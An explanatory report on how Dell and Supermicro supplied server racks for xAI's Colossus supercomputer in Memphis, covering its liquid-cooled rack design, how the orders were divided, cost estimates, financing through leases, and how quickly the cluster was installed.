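# Dell and Supermicro as server suppliers for xAI's Colossus in Memphis

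## What did Dell and Supermicro supply to Colossus?

Colossus is a supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's AI company xAI built in 2024 in a former Electrolux appliance factory to train its chatbot, Grok. It runs on Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI training, in servers from two American manufacturers, Dell Technologies and Supermicro. On 2 September 2024 Musk announced that the first 100,000 GPUs were running after 122 days of work (Fortune, 2024). By February 2025 there were about 200,000, according to *xAI Powers Gro 3 with 200,000 GPUs* (Li_Dan, 2025). *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (SpaceXAI, 2026) gives the current total as more than 220,000. xAI still owns Colossus and has itself been part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed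 to rent all of Colossus, according to *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026), while xAI continues at a newer and larger site, Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity across the two sites, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that SpaceX was still renting computing power to both companies in late November.

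### Who makes what

A GPU only works as part of a computer. For Hopper, the generation that makes up most of Colossus, Nvidia supplies a standard board with eight GPUs, and another company has to build a server around it, with ordinary processors, memory, power supplies, network cards and a chassis. The finished servers go into racks, which are cabinets that also hold the power distribution, cabling and cooling.

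Original design manufacturers (ODMs), such as Wistron, Inventec and Quanta, build boards and chassis under contract for other brands or directly for the largest cloud companies. Original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), such as Dell, Supermicro, HPE and Lenovo, sell complete machines under their own names. They also put the servers into racks, test them together, deliver them and repair what breaks.

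The biggest cloud companies mostly buy servers from original design manufacturers (ODMs) rather than from original equipment manufacturers (OEMs) such as Dell and Supermicro. In *How Dell Is Beating Supermicro*, Patel, Nishball and Goh (2024) put the ODMs' margin on a server at about 2 to 3 percent and wrote that these companies buy from ODMs because they need much less service than other customers. They named xAI, Tesla and the cloud company CoreWeave as the three largest GPU buyers that bought through OEMs.

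On Dell's earnings call of 29 August 2024, chief operating officer Jeffrey Clarke listed what Dell provides to its largest AI customers: integration of whole racks in the factory and testing of the system (stages the industry calls "L11" and "L12"), networking and cabling, and deployment at the customer's site. He was not talking about xAI specifically, but the list fits what xAI would have lacked. Before Colossus, xAI apparently rented most of its computing, including some 16,000 H100s from Oracle, as Data Center Dynamics reported in June 2024. Moving from there to 100,000 GPUs of its own within months would have left xAI little time to assemble the engineering staff that lets Google or Microsoft take bare servers from a contract manufacturer. This explanation of xAI's motives is an inference, though it seems a safe one.

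The reason there were two OEMs is less obvious. Patel and colleagues wrote that through 2023 and into early 2024, Supermicro was the only source for many buyers of this type. Dell had never offered an eight-GPU server for the A100, the generation before Hopper, and was late with one for the H100. Yet by May 2024 it had won business at all three of the big OEM customers. Patel and colleagues rejected the popular explanation that Nvidia steered scarce chips to Dell, arguing that by then a customer could order from either firm and get delivery in the third quarter.

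### A Supermicro rack, from the server up

Most of the public detail about the hardware comes from a single visit. Patrick Kennedy of the hardware site ServeTheHome toured the building in 2024 and described it in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, which disclosed at the top that Supermicro paid for the coverage. Supermicro reissued the article that December as a case study. Kennedy (2024) warned that some images were partly blurred and some passages deliberately vague, because the tour needed approval from Musk and his team. He could not open a server in Memphis because the machines were busy training, so the pictures of the inside show a prototype from a trade show in Denver about a year earlier.

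Supermicro's server is four rack units (4U), or about seven inches, tall. One tray holds an Nvidia board with eight H100 GPUs. The GPUs use direct liquid cooling, in which liquid runs through a metal block, called a cold plate, on top of each chip. A separate tray holds two x86 processors, also under cold plates, and four Broadcom switch chips that move data between the components. Supermicro put the switch chips on the main board, where other designs use an extra board, and cooled them with liquid too.

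Kennedy thought this made the design better than any competitor's, since rivals typically added liquid cooling to an air-cooled server. The photographs show the layout, but his ranking is harder to accept because Supermicro sponsored the article and he gave no measurements to support it. Supermicro's *Leading Liquid-Cooled AI Cluster*, a product page that links to the case study, lists two model numbers for a server of this type, SYS-421GE-TNHR2-LCC and AS-4125GS-TNHR2-LCC. Kennedy did not specify which of them xAI bought.

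Eight of these servers go into a rack, which makes 64 GPUs. At the bottom sits a coolant distribution unit, in effect a pump and a heat exchanger in one box. The liquid makes a circuit:

1. The pump sends cool liquid up a vertical pipe, or manifold, at the side of the rack.
2. From there it enters thin horizontal manifolds, 1U high, at the front of the rack, and hoses carry it into each server.
3. It passes through the cold plates, picks up heat from the chips and returns by the same kind of route, with blue fittings marking the cool side and red the warm.
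4. In the unit at the bottom it gives up its heat to a separate loop of building water, which runs to chillers outside and comes back.

Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* lists the pump unit as 4U tall and describes a manifold between adjacent servers. The servers take up 32 rack units, the manifolds seven or eight, and the pump four. The total of 43 or 44 nearly fills a tall cabinet. The cold plates, manifolds and pump units are part of Supermicro's own cooling system, so xAI had one supplier to contact if a rack leaked.

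The racks are designed to be easy to repair. A technician can undo the hoses' quick-disconnect fittings with one hand, then slide out a tray while the server's chassis stays in the rack. The pump unit has spare pumps and power supplies, and a failed one can be replaced without shutting the rack down. This matters more than it might in an ordinary data centre, because one failed pump would otherwise stop 64 GPUs.

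Fans still cool the memory, power supplies and network cards, which the liquid does not reach. They pull air in at the front and blow it out at the back through a rear-door heat exchanger, which Kennedy compared to a car radiator. The warm air passes over liquid-filled fins and leaves at roughly room temperature. The racks therefore add little heat to the hall, so xAI did not need enormous air handlers. Lockwood, who keeps independent technical notes on large computing systems, pointed out that it is unclear how much of each server's heat leaves by air.

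Each GPU has its own network card with a 400-gigabit-per-second Ethernet link. GPUs in different servers constantly exchange results during training, and if the eight in a server shared one connection, they would spend much of their time waiting. The server's CPUs have a ninth 400-gigabit link on a separate network, which brings the total to 3.6 terabits per second for each server. The GPU network uses Nvidia's BlueField-3 cards and Spectrum-X switching, so Supermicro did not design this part of the system. According to Lockwood, the main switches for the GPU network are in their own racks.

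xAI arranged the GPU racks in groups of eight, with networking for each group, and filled four halls of about 25,000 GPUs each. The count for the first phase follows from that:

| Unit | GPUs in each | Needed for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Server | 8 | 12,500 |
| Rack | 64 | 1,563 |
| Group of eight racks | 512 | about 195 |
| Hall | about 25,000 | 4 |

The published totals are presumably rounded, since the division gives 1,562.5 racks overall and 390.6 for a hall of exactly 25,000 GPUs. Lockwood also arrived at 12,500 servers, with a question mark, and Data Center Frontier gives "almost 200" groups. The table leaves out the additional cabinets that hold switches, storage and general-purpose servers. It also treats every GPU rack as a Supermicro rack, although Musk said Dell supplied half of them, so the true number depends on how many GPUs Dell put in each of its racks.

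Supermicro supplied more than GPU servers. Kennedy also saw racks of its 1U servers with ordinary processors, which prepare data and do other work that would waste a GPU's time. Nearly all the storage servers on the tour were Supermicro's too. They used flash memory instead of spinning disks, which saves power and space in a cluster this large.

The supplier of the storage software is less certain. Kennedy mentioned products from several vendors without naming them. Lockwood credited VAST Data, running on Supermicro hardware and possibly on Dell's, and noted that a competitor, DDN, had also claimed to be the storage provider, but found nothing in the tour video to support DDN's claim. Both companies' claims could be true if xAI ran more than one system. The two accounts agree on the hardware, but Lockwood relied on Kennedy's tour for it, so their agreement adds little evidence.

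### H100, H200 and what came after

The first 100,000 GPUs were all H100s. In a September 2024 post, Musk promised to expand the cluster to 200,000 GPUs, including 50,000 H200s. Taken literally, this means the other 150,000 would be H100s, so the second phase would have been half H100s and half H200s.

Other accounts disagree with Musk's split. Lockwood recorded a plan for 100,000 additional H200s. Data Center Frontier also expected H200s for the expansion but wrongly described them as Blackwell chips, Nvidia's next generation. The H200 is a Hopper GPU with more memory than the H100. Musk's split is the better one to use because it came from the buyer, but it was a forecast. When xAI described the finished cluster in 2026, it listed H100s, H200s and GB200s (which contain Blackwell GPUs) without giving quantities.

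The change from H100 to H200 may not have required Supermicro to alter its racks, because it sells the same 4U server with either chip. Its standard package of 256 GPUs has 20 terabytes of GPU memory with H100s and 36 terabytes with H200s, or roughly 80 and 141 gigabytes per GPU.

### Dell's racks

Outsiders can't describe Dell's racks in Colossus as confidently as Supermicro's. Tom's Hardware's *First in-depth look at Elon Musk's 100,000 GPU AI cluster* notes that the tour gave Kennedy access to the Supermicro servers, but it has no equivalent account of a Dell machine. This has skewed later descriptions. Data Center Frontier, for instance, calls the Supermicro server the "primary building block" of Colossus, close to Kennedy's phrase, when at best it was the building block of Supermicro's share.

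Michael Dell, Dell's founder and chief executive, confirmed the company's involvement in June 2024. He posted a photograph of server racks and wrote that Dell was building an "AI factory" with Nvidia to power Grok, Data Center Dynamics reported. The server model, the cooling and the number of GPUs in each rack can only be inferred from indirect evidence.

The most likely model for the first phase is the PowerEdge XE9680, Dell's air-cooled server for eight GPUs. The liquid-cooled version, the XE9680L, is less likely because Dell designed it around Blackwell GPUs and, when unveiling it in May 2024, promised it only for the second half of the year. xAI had its first 100,000 GPUs running by the beginning of September. The first phase used only H100 GPUs, but the specifications in Dell's *PowerEdge XE9680L* leave out the H100. They include the Blackwell B200 and the H200, though the H200 option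 was to follow after the server's initial release.

Michael Dell's own pictures also showed air-cooled Hopper systems for xAI, according to ServeTheHome. They are reasonably good evidence for the racks he chose to show, but they don't rule out liquid-cooled XE9680Ls among the H200 systems of the second phase, when that model could have been available.

Musk had promised a "liquid-cooled" cluster of 100,000 H100s, a description that could still be accurate even if a large part of the cluster used air-cooled servers. With a rear-door heat exchanger behind an air-cooled server, air takes the heat off the chips and liquid in the door takes it out of the air. Kennedy wrote that these doors let xAI run air-cooled equipment next to liquid-cooled equipment at Colossus, referring to Supermicro's storage and general-purpose servers. Dell's GPU racks could have worked the same way, but whether they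 did is unknown.

The nearest thing to evidence about the density of Dell's racks in Memphis is an example that Dell (2024) published on 21 August, while xAI was completing the first phase. It consists of eight racks, each with eight XE9680s, plus a rack of network switches and rear-door heat exchangers. That is 64 GPUs per rack and 512 per group, the same as in Supermicro's part of Colossus. Dell linked the example to an unnamed customer, "a leading global AI platform" with more than 500 million monthly users, a description too vague to identify xAI. The example does show that Dell could fit 64 GPUs in a rack with air-cooled servers. If it did so in Memphis, supplying half the racks would also mean supplying half the GPUs. If it put fewer servers in each rack, its share of the GPUs would be smaller than its share of the racks.

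Liquid-cooled Dell equipment probably did reach xAI later. Based on an image of a newer Dell rack there, ServeTheHome's "best guess" was a GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia design that links 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack and requires liquid cooling. In a 2026 statement, xAI confirmed that Colossus contains GB200s but did not say who built the racks.

Most or all of a much larger liquid-cooled system that Dell was installing in May 2025 appears to have gone somewhere other than Colossus. The two can be confused because Michael Dell, speaking at the company's conference that month, named Colossus among the "intelligence factories" that Dell serves, then described the system without identifying the customer. Dell's *The Road to an AI Revolution* gives its size as 110,000 GPUs in 2,800 racks. The transcript in *Dell at Dell Technologies World 2025* (2025) has 10,000 GPUs, evidently a slip, because the same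 passage gives 27,500 servers, most of which would then have no GPU. With 110,000 GPUs, each server has four, which matches the GB200 design and rules out the eight-GPU Hopper machines of Colossus's first two phases. If about 200,000 of Colossus's roughly 220,000 GPUs are Hoppers, only about 20,000 can be GB200s, far fewer than this system contains.

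## How were the orders divided between Dell and Supermicro?

The only public figure for the split came from Musk, in a brief post. Michael Dell mentioned no other server maker when he announced his company's role on X on 19 June 2024. Musk confirmed the deal but added that Dell was assembling "half of the racks". When another user asked who had the rest, he answered "SMC", short for Super Micro Computer, according to Reuters' *Dell, Super Micro providing server racks for xAI's supercomputer*. Constellation Research's *Dell Technologies, Supermicro building xAI supercomputer* (2024) gives the same order of events.

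*Nvidia and Dell shares rise on news of ‘AI factory’* (Thomson, 2024) reports that Supermicro's account on X responded with a celebration emoji and a link to its website. OODA Loop reproduced a passage in which the company then confirmed the partnership to Reuters, and insideHPC's *Dell, Supermicro to Build Musks’s Nvidia-Powered xAI Supercomputer* (2024) also mentions the confirmation. The buyer and both sellers therefore agreed on who the suppliers were, but Musk is the only source for the figure of "half".

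A Dell spokesperson told Bloomberg by email that xAI would use XE9680 servers, as Thomson reported. This directly supports the air-cooled model as Dell's part of the first phase, although the spokesperson might have used the name loosely to include the liquid-cooled XE9680L.

### Half the racks, but of what?

None of the three companies published a contract. Data Center Dynamics noted at the time that they had not said how the GPU clusters would be divided. Musk's "half" referred to racks, and the number of GPUs in a rack can vary, so his figure doesn't establish how the GPUs were split.

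If Dell and Supermicro each supplied half the racks, with 32 GPUs (four servers) in each Dell rack and 64 GPUs in each Supermicro rack, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,042 racks from each firm. Dell would then have supplied about 33,000 GPUs, a third of the total. If both firms' racks held the same number of GPUs, each firm would have supplied half.

It is also unclear which racks Musk was counting. If he included the storage and general-purpose cabinets, which seem to have been mostly Supermicro's, Dell's half of all the racks would have been more than half of the GPU racks. He was describing an order in progress, three months before he announced the expansion to 200,000 GPUs, so his figure may not apply to the second phase.

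How the money was divided is even harder to work out, because a liquid-cooled rack includes equipment that an air-cooled one doesn't need, and each supplier would have negotiated its own price for service and installation. GPUs make up most of a rack's cost, so the number of GPUs is probably a better guide to the split than the number of racks, but neither supplier has given that number.

### Testing the $3 billion estimate

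The day after the posts, Woo Jin Ho, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Bloomberg that the server deal "might be worth $3 billion" if xAI was buying 100,000 H100s and each rack cost $1 million, Thomson reported. Ho expected Dell to provide about half of the servers and Supermicro the rest. The quotation doesn't make it quite clear whether the $3 billion covers both suppliers or only Dell, but it is much more likely to cover both, because $3 billion for Dell's half alone would mean only about 17 GPUs per rack.

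Even on the first reading the estimate has a problem. At $1 million each, $3 billion buys 3,000 racks, and 100,000 GPUs spread over 3,000 racks comes to about 33 per rack. Supermicro's racks hold 64. If all the racks were as dense as Supermicro's, either the price per rack or the total has to change:

| Assumption | Racks | Price per rack | Total | Price per GPU, with its share of the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
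| Ho's estimate, about 33 GPUs per rack | 3,000 | $1 million | $3 billion | $30,000 |
| 64 GPUs per rack, same total | 1,563 | $1.92 million | $3 billion | $30,000 |
| 64 GPUs per rack, same price per rack | 1,563 | $1 million | $1.56 billion | about $15,600 |

The last row is hard to believe. It puts a GPU, with its share of the server and the cooling, well below the $25,000 or more that press reports usually gave for an H100 alone. The $3 billion total is therefore more plausible than the price of $1 million a rack. Ho may have been thinking of a rack with four air-cooled servers, for which $1 million would be consistent with $30,000 per GPU. At that price per GPU, a full Supermicro rack would have cost nearly $2 million.

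xAI's actual spending allows a rough check. SpaceX published accounts that include xAI's when it prepared to sell shares to the public. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), capital spending in its AI segment, which includes both xAI and the social network X, was $5.6 billion in 2024. SpaceX also took on $1.7 billion of assets under finance leases that year, which may have included servers. Together these come to $7.3 billion, for everything from GPUs to power equipment and building work.

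At Ho's implied price of $30,000 per GPU, the roughly 200,000 GPUs that xAI had by February 2025 would have cost $6 billion. That fits the accounts, with little room to spare. If xAI had paid for all the GPUs by the end of 2024 and spent nothing on anything else, the average price could have been at most about $36,600. Some of the bills may have fallen due in 2025, so the accounts don't rule out a higher price. They also don't show how the orders were divided between Dell and Supermicro.

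### Did xAI move its orders away from Supermicro?

In November 2024 the Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported that xAI had shifted all of its AI-server orders from Supermicro to Dell. Tom's Hardware put the amount at $6 billion in the headline of its article, *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly shifts $6 billion AI server order*. The article names Dell's contract manufacturers Wistron and Inventec as likely beneficiaries, so the story may have started among Taiwanese suppliers. The article cites no confirmation from xAI, Dell or Supermicro and includes the words "if true".

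UDN attributed this to Supermicro's accounting crisis. The company had not filed its annual report on time, and the US Department of Justice was investigating its accounts and alleged exports to China and Russia. Its shares had fallen 35 percent in one day. Supermicro had until 18 November to give Nasdaq a plan for filing the report. Tom's Hardware warned that a delisting could force the company to repay $1.725 billion of convertible notes immediately.

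This gave a customer with billions of dollars of servers on order good reason to worry. A server maker has to buy GPUs before it can deliver a finished rack, and one that suddenly owes its lenders $1.7 billion may not have the cash. xAI also depended on Supermicro to repair the racks already in Memphis.

Supermicro appointed a new auditor in November, and in December a special committee of its board reported that it had found no misconduct by management. On 25 February 2025 the company filed its overdue accounts, which kept it listed on Nasdaq. But for more than three months after UDN's report, xAI could not have known that the crisis would end this way.

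The reported $6 billion shift could hardly have consisted of racks that Supermicro was about to deliver for the existing cluster. Ho had valued the whole first phase at $3 billion for both suppliers, and AI capital spending in all of 2024 was $5.6 billion. The order must have been mostly future business, perhaps for Blackwell systems, which UDN expected Inventec to be ready to mass-produce in the first quarter of 2025. If so, xAI may not have cancelled anything, but simply have given Dell a purchase that Supermicro had hoped to win.

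Later evidence supports a weaker version of the story. In early December the Greater Memphis Chamber, the city's business association, still listed Supermicro with Dell and Nvidia as hardware providers for Colossus, according to Bloomberg's *Dell Deploys Tens of Thousands of Chips for AI* (2024). This casts doubt on the claim that Supermicro had lost all its xAI orders, though the Chamber might have meant equipment that was already there. The claim that Dell gained a large new order looks better supported, because a report of one followed in February.

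The accounting crisis is also probably not the only reason for Dell's gains. Patel and colleagues found that Dell had won business at xAI by May 2024, several months before Supermicro missed its filing deadline. The crisis would have strengthened Dell's position in negotiations that were already going well for it.

### Dell's "unfair share"

Dell's Jeffrey Clarke came closest to giving a figure for the company's part. In the interview that Bloomberg published in December 2024, he said Dell had gone from a blank sheet of paper to deploying "tens of thousands of GPUs in a handful of months". The Chamber had just announced that Colossus would grow to at least a million GPUs, and Clarke said Dell's job was to win its "unfair share" of them, a sales term for more than a proportional share. He declined to comment on Dell's existing share.

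Clarke was speaking on the record about his own company's deliveries, so his remark is better evidence than UDN's report, but it is imprecise. "Tens of thousands" could equally mean 50,000 GPUs, half of the first phase, or the 33,000 in the example above. It could also mean a larger number if Dell had already delivered part of the second phase. At most, the remark makes it unlikely that Dell's half of the racks consisted mainly of storage or networking cabinets.

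xAI planned the million GPUs for one site but expanded mostly elsewhere. The competition Clarke described was therefore largely for Colossus 2, although nobody outside xAI could have known that at the time.

### The GB200 order

On 14 February 2025, Bloomberg reported in *Dell Nears $5 Billion AI Server Deal for Elon Musk's xAI* that Dell was close to a deal worth more than $5 billion to sell xAI servers with Nvidia's GB200 chips, for delivery that year. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, some of whom warned that details could still change. Dell and Nvidia declined to comment, and xAI did not respond. Data Center Dynamics repeated the report without separate confirmation.

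This may well have been the business UDN had reported about three months earlier. The sums are similar, the seller is the same, and Supermicro had still not filed its accounts. But if Dell was still in the final stages of negotiation in February, xAI can't have moved a firm order of that size to Dell in November. The two reports are compatible only if UDN described an intention as a completed transfer.

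According to January 2025 press reports citing unnamed sources, HPE had also won an order of more than $1 billion for AI servers at X, another Musk company. X was separate from xAI until the two merged that March, so the order counts toward Colossus only if some of the servers went to Memphis, which is unclear. The order suggests that Musk's companies were willing to use a third supplier when the terms suited them.

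Most of the GB200 servers in the Dell deal were probably not for Colossus either. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) put the original cluster at roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s plus about 30,000 GB200s. If the $5 billion deal had covered only those 30,000 GB200s, the price would have been more than $160,000 per GPU, over five times Ho's price for an H100. The deal much more likely covered more GB200s than Colossus had, at a lower price each.

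### Who supplied Colossus 2?

xAI bought the warehouse for Colossus 2 on 7 March 2025, three weeks after the report of the Dell deal. By 22 August Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues could count 119 air-cooled chillers on the site, enough by their estimate to cool about 110,000 GB200s. SpaceX later reported the same number for the first cluster it switched on there.

Michael Dell also described a system of that size in May 2025, evidently built with GB200s, without naming the customer. The reported $5 billion deal is consistent with 110,000 GPUs too, since each would cost about $45,000. That is about 50% more than Ho's figure for an H100, which is believable for a newer chip in a liquid-cooled rack that also includes Nvidia's own CPUs.

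These details make it likely that Dell supplied most or all of the first cluster at Colossus 2, though the timing and rack count leave some doubt. Dell was talking about the system in May, but the earliest racks that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues mention at Colossus 2 are from a July post by Musk. Dell could have been assembling racks in its factories by May, but it had other large customers for GB200s, including CoreWeave. At 72 GPUs per rack, 110,000 GPUs need about 1,530 racks, but Dell spoke of 2,800. The rest might have held switches and other equipment, or Dell might have used a less dense design.

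There is even less evidence of how later orders were divided. The second cluster at Colossus 2 has 110,000 GB300s, the successor to the GB200, and in June 2026 SpaceX was planning to add at least 220,000 more. By September the plan had grown, and Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, put the coming total at almost 1.44 million GPUs. The first 100,000, which Musk said Dell and Supermicro were sharing equally by rack, would be about 7 percent of that.

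### Who paid for the servers?

SpaceX's accounts say more about how xAI financed its hardware than about who built it. Between October 2025 and April 2026 an xAI subsidiary, CTC, signed three equipment leases with Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. The payments over the life of the leases come to $20.2 billion:

| Lease | Agreement signed | Total payments |
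|---|---|---|
| First | October 2025 | $7.0 billion |
| Second | January 2026 | $6.6 billion |
| Third | April 2026 | $6.6 billion |

SpaceX classifies these as sale-and-leaseback deals, in which a company sells equipment to an investor and then rents it back. Under accounting rules they count as loans, so the hardware stays on SpaceX's balance sheet and the money from Valor appears as debt. The lease descriptions name Valor as the lessor but don't name the manufacturer of the "computing and related equipment." Part of the $20.2 billion is the cost of borrowing, so the figure is not a price for servers.

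This arrangement complicates tracing the orders, because a server maker may have sold the machines to CTC, which then sold them to Valor, or Valor may have paid the manufacturer directly. One hint that Valor paid directly at least some of the time is that SpaceX recorded $2.7 billion of equipment purchases in the first quarter of 2026 as non-cash transactions covered by financing. This suggests that a lender or lessor paid the suppliers and the money never passed through SpaceX's bank accounts.

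In the same quarter, SpaceX spent $10.1 billion in cash on property and equipment and received $1.2 billion in "product rebates". It counted the rebates as investing cash flow, so they were probably refunds on equipment it had bought. If so, a server maker's invoices could overstate what xAI finally paid, and prices derived from reported order values could be too high.

SpaceX's purchase commitments do not list server orders separately. At the end of 2025, the company had $25.5 billion of contracts it could not cancel, which it described as mainly for AI infrastructure, cloud capacity and other services. The total also includes a purchase of radio spectrum from the satellite company EchoStar for up to $19.6 billion. If the spectrum is counted at its full price, about $6 billion remains for everything else, including any servers from Dell or Supermicro.

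## How fast were the racks installed, and what did the two firms set up in Memphis?

Musk said Colossus took 122 days "from start to finish". That period ended when the GPUs came online on the weekend of 1 September 2024, so it began around 2 May. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* also dates the groundbreaking to May. The 122 days include work on the building as well as installation of the racks.

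NVIDIA (2024) also reported that training started 19 days after the first rack arrived, but it gave no date for either event. According to Data Center Dynamics, Musk said the cluster went live on 22 July. If training began that day, the first rack arrived around 3 July. Michael Dell's 19 June photograph of racks presumably shows them before delivery.

The 19 days ran until training started, which can happen long before the last rack is in place. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks* wrongly gives them as the time it took to install the whole cluster.

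xAI's own page also states that the company doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days. Counted from 1 September, that would end in early December. Yet the timeline on the same page puts the doubling in February 2025, 276 days after groundbreaking, and 122 and 92 add up to only 214. The likeliest explanation is that xAI started the 92-day count in early November, although Nvidia had described the expansion as under way on 28 October. The second 100,000 GPUs may have taken three months to install, but they were complete five months after the first.

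| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 May 2024 | Work starts | 122 days before Musk's "online" date |
| About 3 July | First rack arrives | 19 days before the cluster went live |
| 22 July | Cluster goes live | Musk's post |
| About 1 September | 100,000 GPUs online | Musk's post of 2 September |
| About 2 February 2025 | 200,000 GPUs | 276 days after the start, by xAI's count |

### How many GPUs were running in July?

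Neither Musk's post nor Nvidia's announcement gives the number of GPUs in use when training began. The best available estimate, about 32,000, comes from Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who worked it out from the electricity supply, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center'*.

Patel first thought the site was drawing only 7 megawatts from the grid, enough for around 4,000 GPUs. Then he found 14 mobile generators in satellite images. At 2.5 megawatts each, they could supply 35 megawatts, and 8 from the grid brought the total to 43. He estimated that 100,000 GPUs would need about 155 megawatts, or 1.55 kilowatts for each GPU and the equipment around it. At that rate, 43 megawatts would run fewer than 28,000 GPUs, so he added that xAI would have to limit the GPUs' power somewhat to run 32,000.

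This is an estimate of how many GPUs the site could power, and fewer may have been in use. Data Center Dynamics doubted that training had started by 22 July, because debugging a new cluster takes time. If training started later, the first rack probably arrived later too. A small training run on a few thousand GPUs would also have made Musk's announcement true.

The September milestone is also in doubt. Patel expected another 50 megawatts of grid power in August at the earliest, which might have brought the total to 64,000 GPUs, and the site's new substation was not due until the fourth quarter. Semafor reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that xAI first ran all 100,000 GPUs at once in late September, which would be nearly five months after work began. Musk may have used "online" to mean that the machines were installed and connected, in which case both accounts could be right.

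Patel seems to have later accepted the construction time. The September 2025 article he wrote with Eliahou Ontiveros and others described the cluster as "erected from scratch in 122 days".

Installing the first phase's 1,563 racks over the 60 days from 3 July to 1 September works out to roughly 26 racks a day from the two suppliers together. If Dell's racks held fewer GPUs, the daily number was higher.

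### What happens before a rack arrives

A rack supplier saves time mainly by moving work from the customer's building to the factory. There, workers mount the servers in the cabinet and connect the power and internal cabling. On a liquid-cooled rack, they also fit the pipes and hoses and check them for leaks. Then they run the whole rack so that a bad GPU or loose fitting shows up where spare parts are close at hand. All this can happen while builders are still preparing the customer's halls, which took roughly the first two months at Colossus.

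Supermicro assembles its racks in San Jose, and customers can then "plug and play", its chief executive, Charles Liang, said at a conference in March 2025 (Gerut, 2025, *Super Micro CEO Charles Liang said he teamed up with Elon Musk's*). The phrase understates the work left in Memphis, where staff still had to connect each rack to power, cooling water and separate switch racks. With one network link per GPU, a rack of 64 GPUs needs at least 64 connections to the switch racks. At 26 racks a day, staff would have had to make almost 1,700 of these connections daily, not counting the cables between switches.

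Factory tests also can't catch every fault that appears once thousands of servers work together. Buntz (2025) reports in *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3* that, at the model's launch, xAI staff recalled mismatched BIOS firmware (the low-level software that starts a server), bad cables and occasional errors caused by cosmic rays. Mismatched firmware would be unsurprising in a cluster with two makes of server, although the staff did not say which machines were affected.

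Supermicro now sells more of this on-site work as a service. In November 2026, its chief revenue officer, Matthew Thauberger, said its teams bring the systems up, run the customer's own workloads and hand over only when everything works (Anthony, 2026, *Deployment services drive Supermicro's race to time to online*). It is unclear how much of this work Supermicro did in Memphis two years earlier and how much it left to xAI.

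### Who made it fast?

Liang told the conference that it took "Elon and Super Micro only 122 days" to finish Colossus. Supermicro claimed more credit in the title of a web page, *How Supermicro Built the xAI Colossus Supercomputer*. Kennedy's article, which Supermicro sponsored, uses the more modest phrase "helped build" in its title. Nvidia wrote that "xAI and NVIDIA" had built Colossus, and mentioned the other suppliers only in a quotation from Musk, who thanked them without naming them. xAI says outsiders said the job would take 24 months, so it took on the project itself.

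Each of these companies had an interest in its own account, and they disagree on how long such a project normally takes. Liang said a year or longer. Nvidia wrote "many months to years" in its announcement, while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly said four years. xAI saved about eight months by Liang's figure and almost four years by Huang's. None of them named a comparable project.

The first rack arrived about 62 days into the 122-day build. Before then, Dell and Supermicro could have helped by having racks ready on time, but work on the building set the pace.

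That building already existed. Ritter and Kirk (2025), in *Former Electrolux facility to house one of the world's largest supercomputers*, reported that the investment firm Phoenix Investors bought the property in late 2023 and had leased it to xAI by March 2024. xAI had therefore found and leased the site before the 122 days began. Because it started with a 785,000-square-foot building, "from scratch" is an overstatement. A new building of that size could hardly have been built in two months.

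Temporary power also saved time. The local utilities approved 150 megawatts for the site but delivered it in stages, and xAI used gas-fired generators in the meantime, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. If xAI had waited for the new substation, the full cluster could not have run before October. Environmental and civil-rights groups challenged the use of the generators under the Clean Air Act.

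Nvidia's part is harder to judge. xAI would have had nothing to install without its GPUs, and a buyer at the back of the queue could have waited months. According to CNBC, an internal Nvidia memo from December 2023 described Musk redirecting 12,000 H100s from Tesla to X. This shows that Musk could move chips between his companies, but not that Nvidia put xAI ahead of other customers. Patel's firm also found that supply had eased by mid-2024, though probably few buyers wanted 100,000 GPUs.

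Dell and Supermicro's main contribution was probably their ability to build racks in large numbers. Each firm supplied half of the first phase, or roughly 780 to 1,040 racks. Supermicro later advertised that it had delivered more than 2,000 liquid-cooled racks since June 2024, without naming the customers, so its half was within its capacity. A supplier that could build only five racks a day would have needed at least five months for its half.

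Factory-built racks made the 122-day build possible, but Dell and Supermicro sold complete racks to other large customers too. If Liang and Nvidia are even roughly right about normal construction times, those customers did not finish in four months. The empty factory, the generators and xAI's willingness to accept the cost and the controversy more likely explain why it was so much faster.

The second phase also fits this view. It took 92 days by xAI's count, which works out to about 17 racks a day if the new racks were as dense as the first ones. That was slower than in the summer, even though both suppliers had more experience by then. The 92 days may include preparing more of the building.

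### Dell's six weeks and six hours

Martin later wrote in *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories*, an article on Nvidia's blog, that one of Dell's largest customers chose it to deploy 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in six weeks. That is nearly 2,400 GPUs a day from one supplier, compared with about 1,700 a day from two suppliers in the first phase of Colossus.

Martin's wording doesn't make clear whether Dell met the schedule or had only won the job. He also wrote that one of Dell's US factories can ship "thousands" of Blackwell GPUs a week, but 100,000 in six weeks is nearly 17,000 a week. To keep that pace, Dell would have needed very high output from one factory every week, several factories, or a stock of finished racks.

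He did not name the customer. It could be xAI, since the number is close to the 110,000 GPUs in Colossus 2's first cluster, but Dell had other very large customers, including CoreWeave, which the article mentions as a buyer of GB200 systems. The description does not fit the first phase of Colossus, where Dell supplied only half the racks.

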